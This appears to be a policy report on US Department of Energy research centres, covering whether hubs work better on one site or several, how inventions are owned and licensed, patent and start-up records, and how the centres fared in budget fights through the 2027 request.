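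DOE could begin with the reactor hub, where the check would take little effort. It could ask the organizations in the software's users' group whether they still use the software, what decisions they have changed because of it and how much they would pay to keep it.

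## Whether a research centre works better on one site or several

DOE wanted each hub to have a central location, but most of its large centres spread their researchers over several sites. The battery hub's scientists belonged to about 20 organizations, and the solar fuels hub had two main laboratories about 550 kilometres apart. Of the first three bioenergy centres, only the one led by Berkeley Lab worked from a single location.

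Research on scientific teams gives DOE's preference some support. People who work near each other are more likely to think up research together, although the effect on their results looks small and may have disappeared in the 2010s. Projects involving more universities also tend to do worse, and sharing a building solves only part of that problem.

### Why DOE wanted people in one place

The Department of Energy argued that the leaders of the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs had understood the need for "close-quarters give-and-take" between basic researchers and the people developing a technology. Some of this contact is unplanned. In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) give the example of Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who met while taking turns at a photocopier and later wrote a 2005 paper showing the promise of mRNA, the basis of the most effective Covid-19 vaccines.

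A shared building also lets a centre buy one expensive instrument for everyone, and chemists can bring fresh samples to it within minutes. The director can change plans faster too. If an electrolyte fails in the morning, the director can meet the chemists and reassign them that afternoon, without first arranging a call among five universities. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force recommended an on-site leader, and thought this mattered more for larger and more applied centres.

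The $10 million DOE allowed each hub for space and equipment could pay for a lease but not a new building. It was about 8% of a hub's maximum award, and a hub would have needed much of the equipment wherever its people worked. DOE expected any hub spread over several sites to have advanced video links. EFRCs had more freedom, as most had members at several institutions and DOE asked only that one institution take clear responsibility for management.

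### What distance does to new ideas

The largest study of the question is by Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*. They compared teams in one city with teams in two or more, using 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patents filed from 1976 to 2020. To pick out breakthroughs, they gave each paper or patent a "disruption" score based on how later authors cite it:

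disruption = (works citing only the paper − works citing both the paper and its sources) ÷ (both of these groups + works citing only the sources)

If 40 later works cite only the new paper, 10 cite both the paper and its sources, and 50 cite only the sources, the score is (40 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.3. A positive score means that most later works that cite the paper do not cite its sources. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

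About 28% of papers by teams in a single city had a positive score, compared with 22% of papers whose authors were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the figures were 67% and 55%. But distant teams also differ from local ones in size, field and experience. When Lin and colleagues adjusted for such differences and compared work by the same people, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points for papers (20.4% against 19.5%) and 1.7 for patents (58.2% against 56.5%). The adjusted figures count any team in more than one city as remote, so they are not directly comparable with the first set, but most of the original gap probably came from the kinds of teams that work at a distance.

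The difference in what people do is larger. Lin and colleagues collected statements of who did what for nearly 90,000 papers and found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both local and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams but only 51% in remote ones. Their share of the experimental work hardly changed. In remote teams, the chance that two authors had conceived the research together also fell from 33% to 23% as the gap between their citation counts widened, while in local teams it stayed at about 34%. This is a good argument for one site if a centre is supposed to train young scientists as well as produce results.

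However, a disruption score is a poor measure of what DOE wanted from a hub. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero, although the Human Genome Project, which DOE helped fund, was very useful. A hub that built on existing chemistry to make a battery five times better might also get a low score.

Chen and colleagues instead followed nearly 13 million teams, each with a fixed set of authors, as members who had shared an institution began to work at different ones. After a split, a team was about 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work, defined as work in the top tenth of disruption scores. That is a drop of roughly a fifth from the usual chance of about 10%.

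But the effect faded in the 2010s and then reversed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to video calls, shared online documents and similar tools, and they found that being together mattered less where team members had good broadband. The University of Oxford announced the result in *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*. Lin and colleagues, however, report that local teams kept their advantage in every period. Carl Benedikt Frey is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers.

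Different definitions of distance may explain part of the reversal. Lin and colleagues treat two universities in Pittsburgh as one location, while Chen and colleagues treat them as a distributed team. The reversal could therefore mean that institutions have become better at working together, even if long distances still cause trouble. Neither study reveals much about the effect of sharing a building, because both count people on opposite sides of a campus as local, and Lin and colleagues also count people at opposite ends of a large city as local.

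A study of one company comes closer to isolating the effect of physical separation. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) describes research on more than 48,000 technology workers at a firm in India. When they moved from the office to their homes during the pandemic, they submitted as many ideas as before, but the ideas were worse on average. When they later divided their time between home and office, they submitted fewer. Because they all worked for the same employer, differences between institutions cannot explain the decline. But the pandemic might, and working alone at home is different from working among colleagues at a second laboratory.

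### What extra institutions do

Most of the evidence on research centres doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of having more institutions. Jonathon Cummings of Duke University and Sara Kiesler of Carnegie Mellon studied 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects that combined more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those that combined fewer. But projects with lead scientists at more universities had worse coordination and fewer good outcomes, according to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. Meeting in person reduced these problems only slightly.

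In an earlier version, *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (2003), Cummings and Kiesler called the problem "geographic dispersion" but measured it by the number of universities, so two universities across the street from each other would have looked as dispersed as two on opposite coasts.

In a later study of 491 projects, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) again found that projects with more universities produced fewer results, including less new knowledge, fewer tools and less training of students. These projects also did less to divide up responsibilities and pass on knowledge, which statistically accounted for the poorer results. The finding is useful because a director can improve coordination. However, it is a correlation, and scientists may bring in more universities when a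 problem is harder.

In a later talk, Cummings (2010) separated the problems caused by distance from those caused by working across universities. Distance leads to less informal conversation, less awareness of colleagues' work, more misunderstandings and longer delays. Universities also differ in their teaching calendars, patent agreements, overhead charges and promotion rules. Video links may help with distance, but they cannot resolve differences between patent agreements. One researcher told Cummings and Kiesler that accounting rules and legal barriers prevented the team from moving a piece of equipment to a partner university that needed it.

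The Joint BioEnergy Institute, the Berkeley centre, had several partner institutions but one location. It could therefore avoid most of the problems caused by distance, but its researchers presumably still had different employers with different rules. To avoid both kinds of problem, DOE would have had to give the whole award to one institution.

### How DOE's centres were laid out

The table combines layouts described by the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, JCAP and Argonne National Laboratory with what happened to each centre.

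| Centre | Layout | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint BioEnergy Institute | One location, several partner institutions | Renewed in 2012 and 2023; won the 2017 competition |
| BioEnergy Science Center | "Highly distributed", with a company among the partners | Renewed in 2012; Oak Ridge won in 2017 with a new centre |
| Solar fuels hub (JCAP) | One building at Caltech and one at Berkeley Lab; partners at Irvine, San Diego and the SLAC accelerator laboratory | Renewed in 2015 with less money |
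| Battery hub (JCESR) | More than 180 researchers from 20 organizations, led from Argonne | Renewed in 2018 at a similar budget |
| Reactor hub (CASL) | Led from Oak Ridge, with industrial partners elsewhere | Renewed in 2015 |
| Buildings hub | Headquarters at the Philadelphia Navy Yard; about 25 partners | Lost more than half its funding; not renewed |

Neither one site nor several has clearly worked better. The buildings hub had a central location and did worst, while DOE renewed the widely spread battery hub. We can't learn much about layout from renewals, because there are so few centres and they work on such different problems.

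The three bioenergy centres could have been a much better test. They began in the same year with the same funding and very similar goals, but one was on a single site and another was widely spread. However, DOE reviewed them separately until their third year. The task force wanted a single committee to review all three periodically and compare their effectiveness. No DOE study appears to have compared results by layout, either for these centres or for any of DOE's others.

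The single site should have made contact easier between the Berkeley centre's plant scientists and microbiologists, though the centre had to bring them all to one place. The Oak Ridge centre could leave its specialists where they were, but had to coordinate them at a distance. Both lead institutions have kept their funding since, so it is unclear which arrangement worked better.

The solar fuels hub had the equipment and staff of two strong institutions, and access to powerful X-ray sources at Berkeley Lab and SLAC, but it had to run two laboratories and bring its people together. The travel was cheap. The two all-hands meetings that government auditors questioned cost about $62,000 each, roughly a quarter of one percent of a year's budget.

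Rivalry might have been a bigger risk. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) cites research in which teams split into two groups at two sites had the most conflict and the least trust. This hub was split in much the same way, but there is no public sign that Caltech and Berkeley Lab had this problem. A hub with one large headquarters and many small outposts has a different weakness, which is that people at the outposts tend to have less influence and others may not notice when they are stuck.

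The battery hub was exposed to that weakness, and its managers relied on frequent in-person meetings at all levels. They dropped lithium-oxygen batteries within two and a half years, but they based that decision on cost calculations, which are easy to share between sites. The decision would be stronger evidence for a spread-out hub if it had depended on dozens of half-understood laboratory results.

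### The case for spreading out

The battery hub also shows why a director might accept these drawbacks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of its partners, had a microscope set up to look inside a battery as it charged and discharged. Argonne could not have moved that laboratory to Illinois, and few professors would give up a permanent job to join a hub with five years of funding. The best specialist in magnesium electrolytes, even 2,000 kilometres away, is probably a better choice than a local chemist who has to learn the subject.

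Lin and colleagues' data give this argument some support. Remote teams were more likely than local ones to combine disciplines (36% against 29% for papers), and their work received more citations on average, perhaps partly because well-known scientists have more distant collaborators. A centre with many sites also gives members of Congress from more districts a reason to defend it.

### Which work needs one roof

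A single site helps a centre most at the beginning, when its scientists are still deciding what to try. Lin and colleagues found the largest drop in joint work at this stage, and much of what people know then is hard to write down. A single site is also likely to help when a centre is building a device whose parts affect one another, as the solar fuels hub was, because the people making the parts need to test them together and argue about the results.

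Other work can move elsewhere once the team has defined it clearly. A group in another state can simulate cathode materials or measure the lifetime of a finished catalyst, as long as everyone agrees on the tests. The National Research Council suggests dividing complex work into modules so that most of the discussion happens among people at the same site. It cites a study of 120 complex software and hardware projects, in which working across cities was associated with slower replies, more requests for clarification and more repeated work. The reactor hub's software was well suited to modules because separate programs handled the neutrons, the water and the fuel. Making those programs work together is harder to divide.

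Separate sites can be an advantage when a funder wants independent answers. Two teams at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, built different detectors and searched for the Higgs particle separately. Physicists trusted the discovery more because the two teams got broadly consistent results.

Distance also changes how a director should manage. In a study of 101 teams cited by the National Research Council, shared leadership was significantly related to performance in teams that worked mostly at a distance, but leadership from the top was not. This weakens the case for DOE's idea of a hub director who follows the research daily and reassigns people at will. A director with 20 organizations probably has to let a leader at each site make many of those decisions.

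The National Academies caution that there is still little research on science teams and that many of their recommendations come from studies of other kinds of team. They want funders to pay for travel and meetings. A hub on several sites could sensibly use that money to bring its main scientists together for weeks at a time in the first year, while they are choosing what to work on, and again when they start to assemble the prototype.

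## Industry partners and the ownership of inventions

The members of a hub work for different employers, and each kind of employer has its own patent rules. If a university chemist, a laboratory physicist and a company engineer invent a battery electrolyte together, all three employers may have a claim to it, and the company's share may belong to the government. A manufacturer that wants exclusive use of the electrolyte has to reach a deal with every owner.

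The battery hub, JCESR, tried to solve this by having its members sign a single agreement before they applied for DOE funding. The agreement probably helped scientists share ideas, but few products followed.

### Who owns an invention by default

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities, nonprofits and small companies keep the inventions they make with federal money. But under a 1974 energy research law, the government owns the inventions large companies make with such money unless DOE waives its claim, according to an applicant guide from USCAR, the research organization of American carmakers.

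National laboratories follow their operating contracts, which usually let the contractor own what its staff invent. Under *Energy Innovation Hub Program* (2023), the Department of Energy's call for new battery hubs, the department pays laboratories through those contracts, and the call's administrative terms do not apply to the laboratories. Scientists in the same hub can therefore work under different legal terms.

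DOE often waives its claim to inventions in advance. For the solar fuels hub, its *Statement of Considerations* offered large companies ownership of their inventions if they paid at least 20% of the cost of their work. In a later waiver for large companies, the Department of Energy (2022) reasoned that a company with patent rights would probably put an invention to use sooner than the government would.

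Under the conditions of the solar fuels waiver, the government could use the inventions itself and kept "march-in" rights, which let it require an owner to license an invention to others if, for example, the owner is not developing it. Companies had to manufacture the resulting products mostly in the United States unless they could show that this was not commercially feasible. If someone bought a controlling interest in a company, the company's rights were suspended until DOE approved the sale. In June 2021 DOE decided to extend a domestic manufacturing condition to small companies and nonprofits as well, and its *37 CFR 401.14 DOE Modified Patent Rights Clause* (2024) includes that condition.

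### One invention under JCESR's plan

Crabtree (2015), in *Written Statement of George Crabtree*, told a House subcommittee that everyone who took JCESR's money had to accept its intellectual property plan and a shared nondisclosure agreement. So if a chemist at the University of Illinois and a physicist at Argonne invented an electrolyte for a magnesium battery, they could discuss it freely from the start.

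The inventors first report the electrolyte to their employers. They should do this before publishing, because publishing can mean losing patent rights. Berkeley Lab (2010), another member of the hub, required employees to get approval from its patent counsel or intellectual property staff before making an invention public.

JCESR's plan had standard terms for deciding who owned inventions. Under the example terms in the Department of Energy's *Model Intellectual Property Management Plan*, each institution owns what its own staff invent, and two institutions that invent something together own it jointly and split the licensing costs and income equally. But under American patent law, either owner can normally license a joint patent without asking the other, so neither alone can promise a company exclusive use.

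JCESR dealt with this by letting Argonne license inventions for the whole hub. Patent and legal staff from every member met regularly to discuss possible licences. According to the case study for the U.S. Department of Energy, Argonne could also license older patents that members had contributed. It could therefore offer the new electrolyte with, for example, a cathode from Berkeley Lab. Combined licences are useful because a company with rights to only one part of a battery may not be able to build a working cell.

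The hub's industrial members had no automatic right to an exclusive licence, and outsiders could also apply. Laboratories generally have to give other companies a chance to apply. Berkeley Lab's *What it Takes to be a Licensee* describes a practice called "Fairness of Opportunity", in which the lab advertises each technology to large and small companies before licensing it. Argonne National Laboratory also asks a company for a commercialization plan before it grants a licence.

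By June 2015, JCESR had 26 invention disclosures (inventors' reports to their employers) and a dozen patent applications. It had pursued only two licences. Crabtree expected to complete one soon, with a company from the hub's affiliate program. JCESR had ended negotiations over the other after a year because the rights might eventually have passed to foreign owners.

### What companies did and what they paid

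JCESR had four industrial partners, although one, Clean Energy Trust, was a nonprofit that connected the hub with investors. Dow knew about battery materials, Applied Materials about manufacturing equipment, and Johnson Controls about making batteries. Their chief executives sat on the hub's governance committee with the heads of the laboratories and universities.

Johnson Controls, then the largest maker of lead-acid batteries, agreed with JCESR on what a prototype would have to achieve before the company would consider manufacturing it. The criteria included energy, power, cycle life and charging rate. The scientists learned from them what a customer needed, but Johnson Controls did not commit to making anything. The company sold its battery business in 2019, which shows the risk of a hub depending on one manufacturer.

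Other companies gave advice. A committee with members from General Electric and General Atomics told JCESR to be clearer about what each prototype was for. A group of venture capital firms met twice a year to look for inventions that could become businesses. Companies could also give a hub a place to test its work, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did for the reactor hub.

Affiliate membership was the loosest form of partnership. JCESR asked prospective affiliates only for an email about their work on energy storage, and more than 100 organizations joined. They included General Motors, Bosch and LG Chem, but also the Chicago Transit Authority and the Town of Normal, Illinois. The number of affiliates is therefore a poor measure of how much industry was willing to invest in the hub.

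According to Ames National Laboratory, the critical materials hub charges affiliates $500 a year if they are universities, nonprofits or companies with fewer than 25 employees, and $2,500 if they are larger companies. The Department of Energy's *Critical Materials Institute Gains Ten Industrial and Research Affiliates* lists the benefits, which include meeting students the company might hire and, as far as the fairness rules allow, hearing early about inventions available for licensing. This gives affiliates a head start but no right to a licence. A hundred companies paying the higher fee would bring in $250,000 a year, or 1% of a typical hub's budget, so the fees can't be an important source of money.

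A company that wants to do research with the hub becomes a team member instead. Ames National Laboratory's *CMI Membership* says that team members either receive a research subcontract or share the costs, and all of them must sign the intellectual property plan.

It is hard to tell how much companies contributed to JCESR. JCESR's closing statement combined later industry funding with funding from DOE's applied offices and gave no value for company staff's time.

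### Patents, licences and start-ups

Most of the totals below come from an undated Department of Energy summary. The figures for JCESR alone come from the hub's web page and licensing page, and those for the two battery EFRCs come from the DOE Office of Science.

| Centre or program | Disclosures | Patent applications | Patents | Licences | Start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioenergy Research Centers | 670 | 433 | 112 | 224, including options | 18 |
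| All EFRCs | More than 550 | – | More than 160 | At least 100 | – |
| Battery and solar fuels hubs together | More than 125 | 125 | – | – | 3, all from the battery hub |
| Battery hub (JCESR) alone | 87 | 34 | More than 30 | – | 3 |
| Argonne battery EFRC, to May 2016 | 21 | 19 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Binghamton battery EFRC, to May 2016 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 | – |

DOE's summary counts 104 EFRCs, which fits the period after the 2022 contest, but its figures for the hubs appear to be several years older. It also leaves out the hubs under the applied offices, such as the reactor hub. By March 2026 the EFRCs had 270 patents.

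The bioenergy centres have the strongest record. DOE had offered them $780 million by the end of their second term, or a little over $1 million per invention disclosure, compared with almost $3 million for JCESR. Biological inventions may be easier to license separately, because a company can add one enzyme to an existing process. The count of 224 licences overstates how widely companies took up the centres' technology, because only 21 firms had licensed it. Many of the licences were probably options (rights to take a licence later) or repeat deals with the same firm.

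JCESR reported 70 invention disclosures for its first five years and later 87 in all, but only 66 inventions in its closing statement. Several disclosures can describe one invention, which may explain the difference. JCESR also reported more than 30 patents from 34 applications, which is odd because patent offices reject many applications.

### What two start-ups owed to their centres

Yet-Ming Chiang, a lead scientist at JCESR, helped found Form Energy, the start-up that took up the hub's sulfur battery. Brushett (2021), in *Written Statement of Fikile Brushett*, told Congress that the hub and the company had taken the battery "from initial concept to commercialization in less than five years". But the factory that Form Energy later built in West Virginia makes iron-air batteries, not sulfur ones.

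JCESR can fairly claim to have helped start the company, but its claim to the iron-air battery is weaker. Some of the earlier research may still have been useful, because both batteries take oxygen from the air. The other two JCESR start-ups, Sepion and Blue Current, were working on membranes and solid electrolytes in 2021.

SiNode Systems, which came out of the Argonne battery EFRC, stayed closer to its original invention. It later changed its name to NanoGraf and continued to develop silicon materials for battery electrodes. But the EFRC opened in August 2009 and the main paper on the silicon and graphene material came out in 2010, so some of the idea may predate the centre. SiNode also owed part of its progress to DOE's small-business program, which gave it $150,000 in 2013 and $1 million in 2014.

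### Delays, secrets and favoured members

Companies may find a hub's rules too slow. JCESR's early agreement let scientists share ideas without negotiating each time, but it could not make licensing quick, and the hub lost a year on a negotiation it later abandoned. Settling the question of foreign ownership first might have saved much of that time.

The manufacturing rule is a bigger obstacle. Brushett told Congress that lithium-ion production was already established overseas, so many of the companies best able to make a new battery were foreign. A start-up may also be harder to sell if the buyer needs DOE's approval to keep the patent rights. DOE can reasonably answer that Congress paid for the research partly to create American jobs. But requiring American manufacturing leaves fewer companies to choose from, so some inventions will probably go unused.

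Companies also worry about losing control of what they already know. Guidance from CESMII (2005), a manufacturing institute sponsored by DOE, describes this as a common concern for anyone joining a research team. An agreement can exclude a company's existing patents or require it to license only what the team needs. JCESR went further by pooling older patents, but its public accounts do not list what the companies contributed.

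Some of the most valuable knowledge is unpatented. Battery manufacturers learned much of it in their own factories and have little reason to share it with competitors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, by contrast, has told companies that it cannot keep trade secrets because it is a federal facility, so it licenses only patents and copyrights. Johnson Controls found a sensible compromise by telling JCESR what a battery had to do without revealing how it made its own batteries.

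JCESR's licensing rules gave its industrial partners no exclusive rights in advance, which partly addresses the objection that public money serves a few members. But those partners also helped govern the hub and could see results before outsiders did, and open licensing does not remove that advantage.

The Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy has since gone further, and now prefers to make the technology it funds freely available or license it to more than one company (Department of Energy, 2024). This makes sense for simulation software, which many companies can use at once. It would work less well for a new battery, because a company may not spend years building a factory if competitors can use the same invention. JCESR took a reasonable middle course by publishing data and computer codes and licensing its patents.

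### What patent counts cannot show

A patent on the sulfur battery counts the same whether Form Energy sells the battery or abandons it. Patent counts also don't measure the knowledge people take to new jobs. Amashukeli and colleagues wrote that hundreds of researchers from the solar fuels hub moved to industry, including to Intel, Dow and 3M. That seems high for a hub that trained about 250 people, but even a few dozen researchers could have been more useful to those companies than a licence.

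DOE could find out more about how the patents are used. Its waiver for the solar fuels hub lets it require companies to report how they are using their inventions. If it collected such reports for every centre, it could publish how many inventions are in products on sale and how much those products earn.

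## Which centres survived changes of administration

A centre needs years of steady funding before it has much to license, but Congress decides each year how much money it gets. Most of DOE's centres have kept their funding. Between 2017 and 2020, the first Trump administration tried at least once to end each of the five hubs that existed then, and Congress refused every time. For 2027, the second Trump administration wants to keep the battery and solar fuels hubs at their full budgets while cutting related ordinary research grants by nearly half.

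The Energy Earthshot Research Centers, which DOE launched in 2023, did much worse. BES gave them $7 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026. They shared most of the features that people usually credit for the hubs' survival, so they are a useful test of those explanations.

### Requests and final budgets

From the 2009 fight onwards, the Obama administration wanted more hubs than Congress would fund, and Congress cut the buildings hub. This reversed in 2017, when Congress wanted more hubs than the new administration did. The table shows what the Trump administrations requested and what followed.

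| Fiscal year | The administration's request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | End the battery, solar fuels and reactor hubs and ARPA-E; cut EFRCs from $110 million to $98.9 million | Kept the hubs, held EFRCs at $110 million and raised ARPA-E from $306 million to $353 million |
| 2019 | Keep the battery and solar fuels hubs; end the reactor hub and ARPA-E | Kept them all |
| 2020 | Raise EFRCs to $130 million and solar fuels from $15 million to $20 million; end the reactor hub and ARPA-E | Raised ARPA-E to a record $425 million; the reactor hub finished its last term |
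| 2021 | End the critical materials and desalination hubs and ARPA-E | Kept all three |
| 2026 | Cut ARPA-E from $460 million to $200 million | Gave ARPA-E $350 million and held the hubs and EFRCs level |
| 2027 | Keep the battery and solar fuels hubs level; cut EFRCs to $118.6 million and ARPA-E to $200 million | No final law yet |

Under President Biden, the administration again asked for more money than Congress provided. For 2023, for example, it requested $700 million for ARPA-E and received $470 million.

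### How the hubs got through 2018

The 2018 budget request was the most serious threat to the hubs. The Department of Energy's *Basic Energy Sciences FY 2018 Congressional Budget Justification* requested 16% less for BES than in 2016 and proposed cutting spending on "later-stage fundamental research". It included no money for the battery or solar fuels hub and stated that DOE would not renew the battery hub, whose first term was about to end. *Trump Budget Cuts DOE Office of Science by 17%, Prioritizes Advanced Computing* (Henry, 2017) reported that the Bioenergy Research Centers' budget would have fallen by nearly half, to $40 million.

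House appropriators agreed to end the hubs. But on the House floor, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, won an amendment that restored their funding just before the House passed the bill on July 26, 2017. Physics Today's *DOE research institutes face uncertain future* (2017) listed four hubs whose funding the amendment restored: batteries, solar fuels, reactor simulation and critical materials. The same House bill would have ended ARPA-E.

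The Senate committee's bill was much more generous, keeping the hubs and offering ARPA-E $330 million, more than the agency had ever received. Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, chaired the subcommittee that wrote it. He strongly supported ARPA-E and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which led the reactor hub. "We should not pretend to balance the budget by cutting national laboratories," he said when the request came out. Physics Today noted that the fate of a program marked for closure usually depends on whether a chairman takes a particular interest in it.

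The final law gave the battery hub $24.1 million and the solar fuels hub $15 million, the same amounts as in 2017, according to the Association of American Universities' *FY2018 Department of Energy Appropriations* (2018). AIP reported $25 million for critical materials and $20 million for the desalination hub, which DOE had not yet set up.

A hub that had achieved very little would probably still have survived 2018. Congress gave BES $2.09 billion that year, about a third more than the administration had requested, and funded nearly everything on the list of proposed cuts. It also funded two of BES's five centres for nanoscale science and EPSCoR, a program for states that receive little federal research money, although the request had no money for them.

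DOE's next budget request, for 2019, asked for full funding for both BES hubs, and in September 2018 DOE renewed the battery hub, 16 months after announcing that it would not. It did not explain the reversal, but its 2019 request for BES was about $300 million larger than its 2018 request. DOE seems to have considered the hubs worth funding, but less important than its core research when money was short.

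By 2020 the order of preference had changed. The Department of Energy's *Basic Energy Sciences FY 2020 Congressional Budget Justification* (2019) proposed cutting the BES budget by 14% but raising funding for EFRCs by 18% and for solar fuels by a third. Funding for the core program in photochemistry and biochemistry would have fallen by 15%. DOE planned to use the extra EFRC money for subjects it considered urgent, such as quantum information and microelectronics. It could do this through a single competition, whereas redirecting hundreds of small grants takes years.

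### The objection to hubs as a form of funding

The hubs under the applied offices had a harder time. AIP reported that the 2020 budget request was the third in a row to propose ending the reactor hub, although by then the hub was close to finishing its second and final term. Its budget had grown from $24 million in 2017 to about $28 million.

In its 2021 budget request, DOE objected to the hub model itself. *FY21 Budget Request* (Thomas, 2020) reports that DOE wanted to dissolve the critical materials hub at Ames and replace it with a larger group of national laboratories. DOE's reason was that "the mortgaging of future appropriations reduces budgetary flexibility". Once DOE has promised a team five years of work, it can't easily spend the fourth year's money on something else, even though Congress has not yet provided that money.

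This is a drawback of hubs, and it grows with the number of them. But it is also the reason for having them, because few scientists would move to a new project that DOE might drop after a year. The proposed group of laboratories would have needed steady money too, but it would have been easier to shrink, since laboratories can move staff to other work and the universities in the hub could not.

DOE was still interested in the subject, since the same request included $131 million for a new department-wide initiative on critical minerals. Working on a popular subject therefore didn't protect the centre from the administration, though Congress kept it.

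### What the 2027 request would keep

The 2027 request follows the pattern of 2020 but is more extreme. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Basic Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and are in millions of dollars.

| BES budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Frontier Research Centers | 130.0 | 130.0 | 118.6 | −9% |
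| Battery hubs | 25.9 | 25.9 | 25.9 | None |
| Solar fuels hubs | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | None |
| Energy Earthshot Research Centers | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Photochemistry and biochemistry | 99.7 | 86.0 | 30.8 | −64% |
| Scattering and instrumentation | 81.4 | 68.3 | 16.8 | −75% |
| Four other core research programs | 548.3 | 518.9 | 296.7 | −43% |
| X-ray sources and other shared facilities | 1,388.8 | 1,411.7 | 1,459.4 | +3% |
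| All of BES, including lines not shown | 2,588.3 | 2,528.5 | 2,146.1 | −15% |

Funding for the six core research programs would fall from $673 million to $344 million, which accounts for most of the cut to BES. These programs fund much of BES's work by single investigators and small groups, though some of the money goes to quantum and microelectronics centres. The hubs and EFRCs together would lose only 6% of their funding, and their share of BES's spending on materials and chemistry research would rise from 20% to 30%.

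The centres have an advantage here because DOE has already promised them money, a practice it complained about in 2020 as "mortgaging". Most of the 2027 EFRC budget would pay for the last year of the 2024 awards and the second year of those due in 2026. DOE can save money on core research simply by making fewer new grants. For most of the core programs, the request says only that reductions will follow "programmatic priorities".

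Under the budget request, the solar fuels hubs LiSA and CHASE would keep all their funding, while the field around them, photochemistry (the study of chemical reactions driven by light), would lose nearly two-thirds of its BES funding. This may not be good for the hubs in the long run. Many of the people and ideas for the next solar fuels competition would have to come from that field. The hubs also rely on outside groups to check their results, and those groups would have less money to do it.

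DOE's total for BES in 2026 is $150 million lower than the $2.68 billion that Villafranca and others give. The proposed cut is 15% of DOE's total, or 20% of the higher one. The difference is probably a separate $150 million for the Office of Science, which the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* lists among the year's additional funding moves. The hubs and EFRCs have their own budget lines, so the choice of total doesn't affect their figures.

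### The House bill and the unfinished budget

The House Appropriations Committee rejected the cut to EFRCs. Its bill would give them $130 million and keep funding flat for both pairs of hubs. ARPA-E would get $300 million, which is $100 million more than the request but 14% less than in 2026. FASEB's *Washington Update* reported that the committee defeated an amendment to take $1.4 billion from the Office of Science and approved the bill by 34 votes to 25 after a meeting on May 20.

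The committee agreed with the administration that DOE's applied offices should get nothing for research on wind, solar power and hydrogen, which received $480 million in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. But it would keep funding two centres that aim to make fuel from sunlight.

There is no final 2027 budget. In early September, unusually early, Congress passed a stopgap that runs to December 11, which kept the government funded past the midterm elections (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Another stopgap will most likely follow. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the White House had suggested March 31 as the new end date, while some Democrats preferred February. A stopgap generally continues the previous year's funding, so the centres could be halfway through the fiscal year before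 they know their budgets.

### The Energy Earthshots

The Biden administration began the Energy Earthshots in June 2021. The name recalled the moonshot, and each Earthshot set a target for one technology, usually a price to reach within about a decade. Eight had begun by the end of 2023, including these six:

| Earthshot | Target |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen | $1 per kilogram of clean hydrogen within a decade, an 80% cut |
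| Long-duration storage | A 90% cut within a decade in the cost of grid storage lasting at least 10 hours |
| Carbon removal | Less than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide taken from the air and stored |
| Enhanced geothermal | $45 per megawatt-hour by 2035, a 90% cut |
| Floating offshore wind | $45 per megawatt-hour by 2035, a cut of more than 70% |
| Industrial heat | Technologies with at least 85% lower greenhouse gas emissions by 2035 |

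The Earthshots' targets, like the battery hub's, were easy for outsiders to check. But the Earthshots allowed about ten years instead of five, and they left the later stages to other parts of DOE.

The applied offices led most of the work, and the Office of Science was to supply the missing knowledge. In September 2023, DOE announced $264 million for 29 teams. Eleven were Energy Earthshot Research Centers (EERCs), all led by national laboratories, and the other 18 were university teams. The EERCs were to receive $195 million, or about $18 million each on average, a little more than the largest EFRC awards of 2022. Argonne, for example, led a centre on making steel with electricity, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led one on floating wind turbines.

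The EERCs were meant to fill the gap between the two kinds of office. An applied office might know that a part of an electrolyser wears out too soon without knowing why, and an EFRC might study how such materials break down without asking which failure costs the industry most. An EERC would start from the applied office's problem and do the basic science it required. This was close to the original idea of a hub, except that the EERC did not have to build the prototype.

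The design was sensible, but it had little time to work. Three programs in the Office of Science shared the cost, and BES's share had fallen to zero by the 2026 budget, little more than two years after the announcement. This does not prove that DOE cancelled the awards, since a centre can keep spending money from earlier years and the other two programs may have continued to pay. It is unclear how many of the 11 centres are still operating or whether any will finish their planned work.

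### The awards DOE cancelled in 2025

The second Trump administration changed DOE's research by cancelling awards as well as by going through Congress. In May 2025 DOE cancelled 24 awards worth $3.7 billion from its Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which helped companies build the first full-sized plants to use a new technology. In October it announced it was ending another 321 awards, worth about $7.56 billion, for 223 projects. It said the projects did not meet the country's energy needs or were not economically viable.

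The October awards came from six parts of DOE: ARPA-E and the offices for demonstrations, energy efficiency, the power grid, manufacturing and fossil energy. The Office of Science was not among them, so the announcement does not appear to have affected any EFRC or the battery and solar fuels hubs. The 2027 budget request describes 2026 as the third year of support for the EFRCs chosen in 2024, which suggests that they were still running as planned. Individual universities could still have lost grants.

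Two other hubs, for critical materials and desalination, belonged to the efficiency office, which was on the list. But national laboratories lead both, and DOE pays its laboratories mainly through their operating contracts. The October cancellations applied to grants and similar agreements, so these hubs were less exposed than a company with a grant from the same office.

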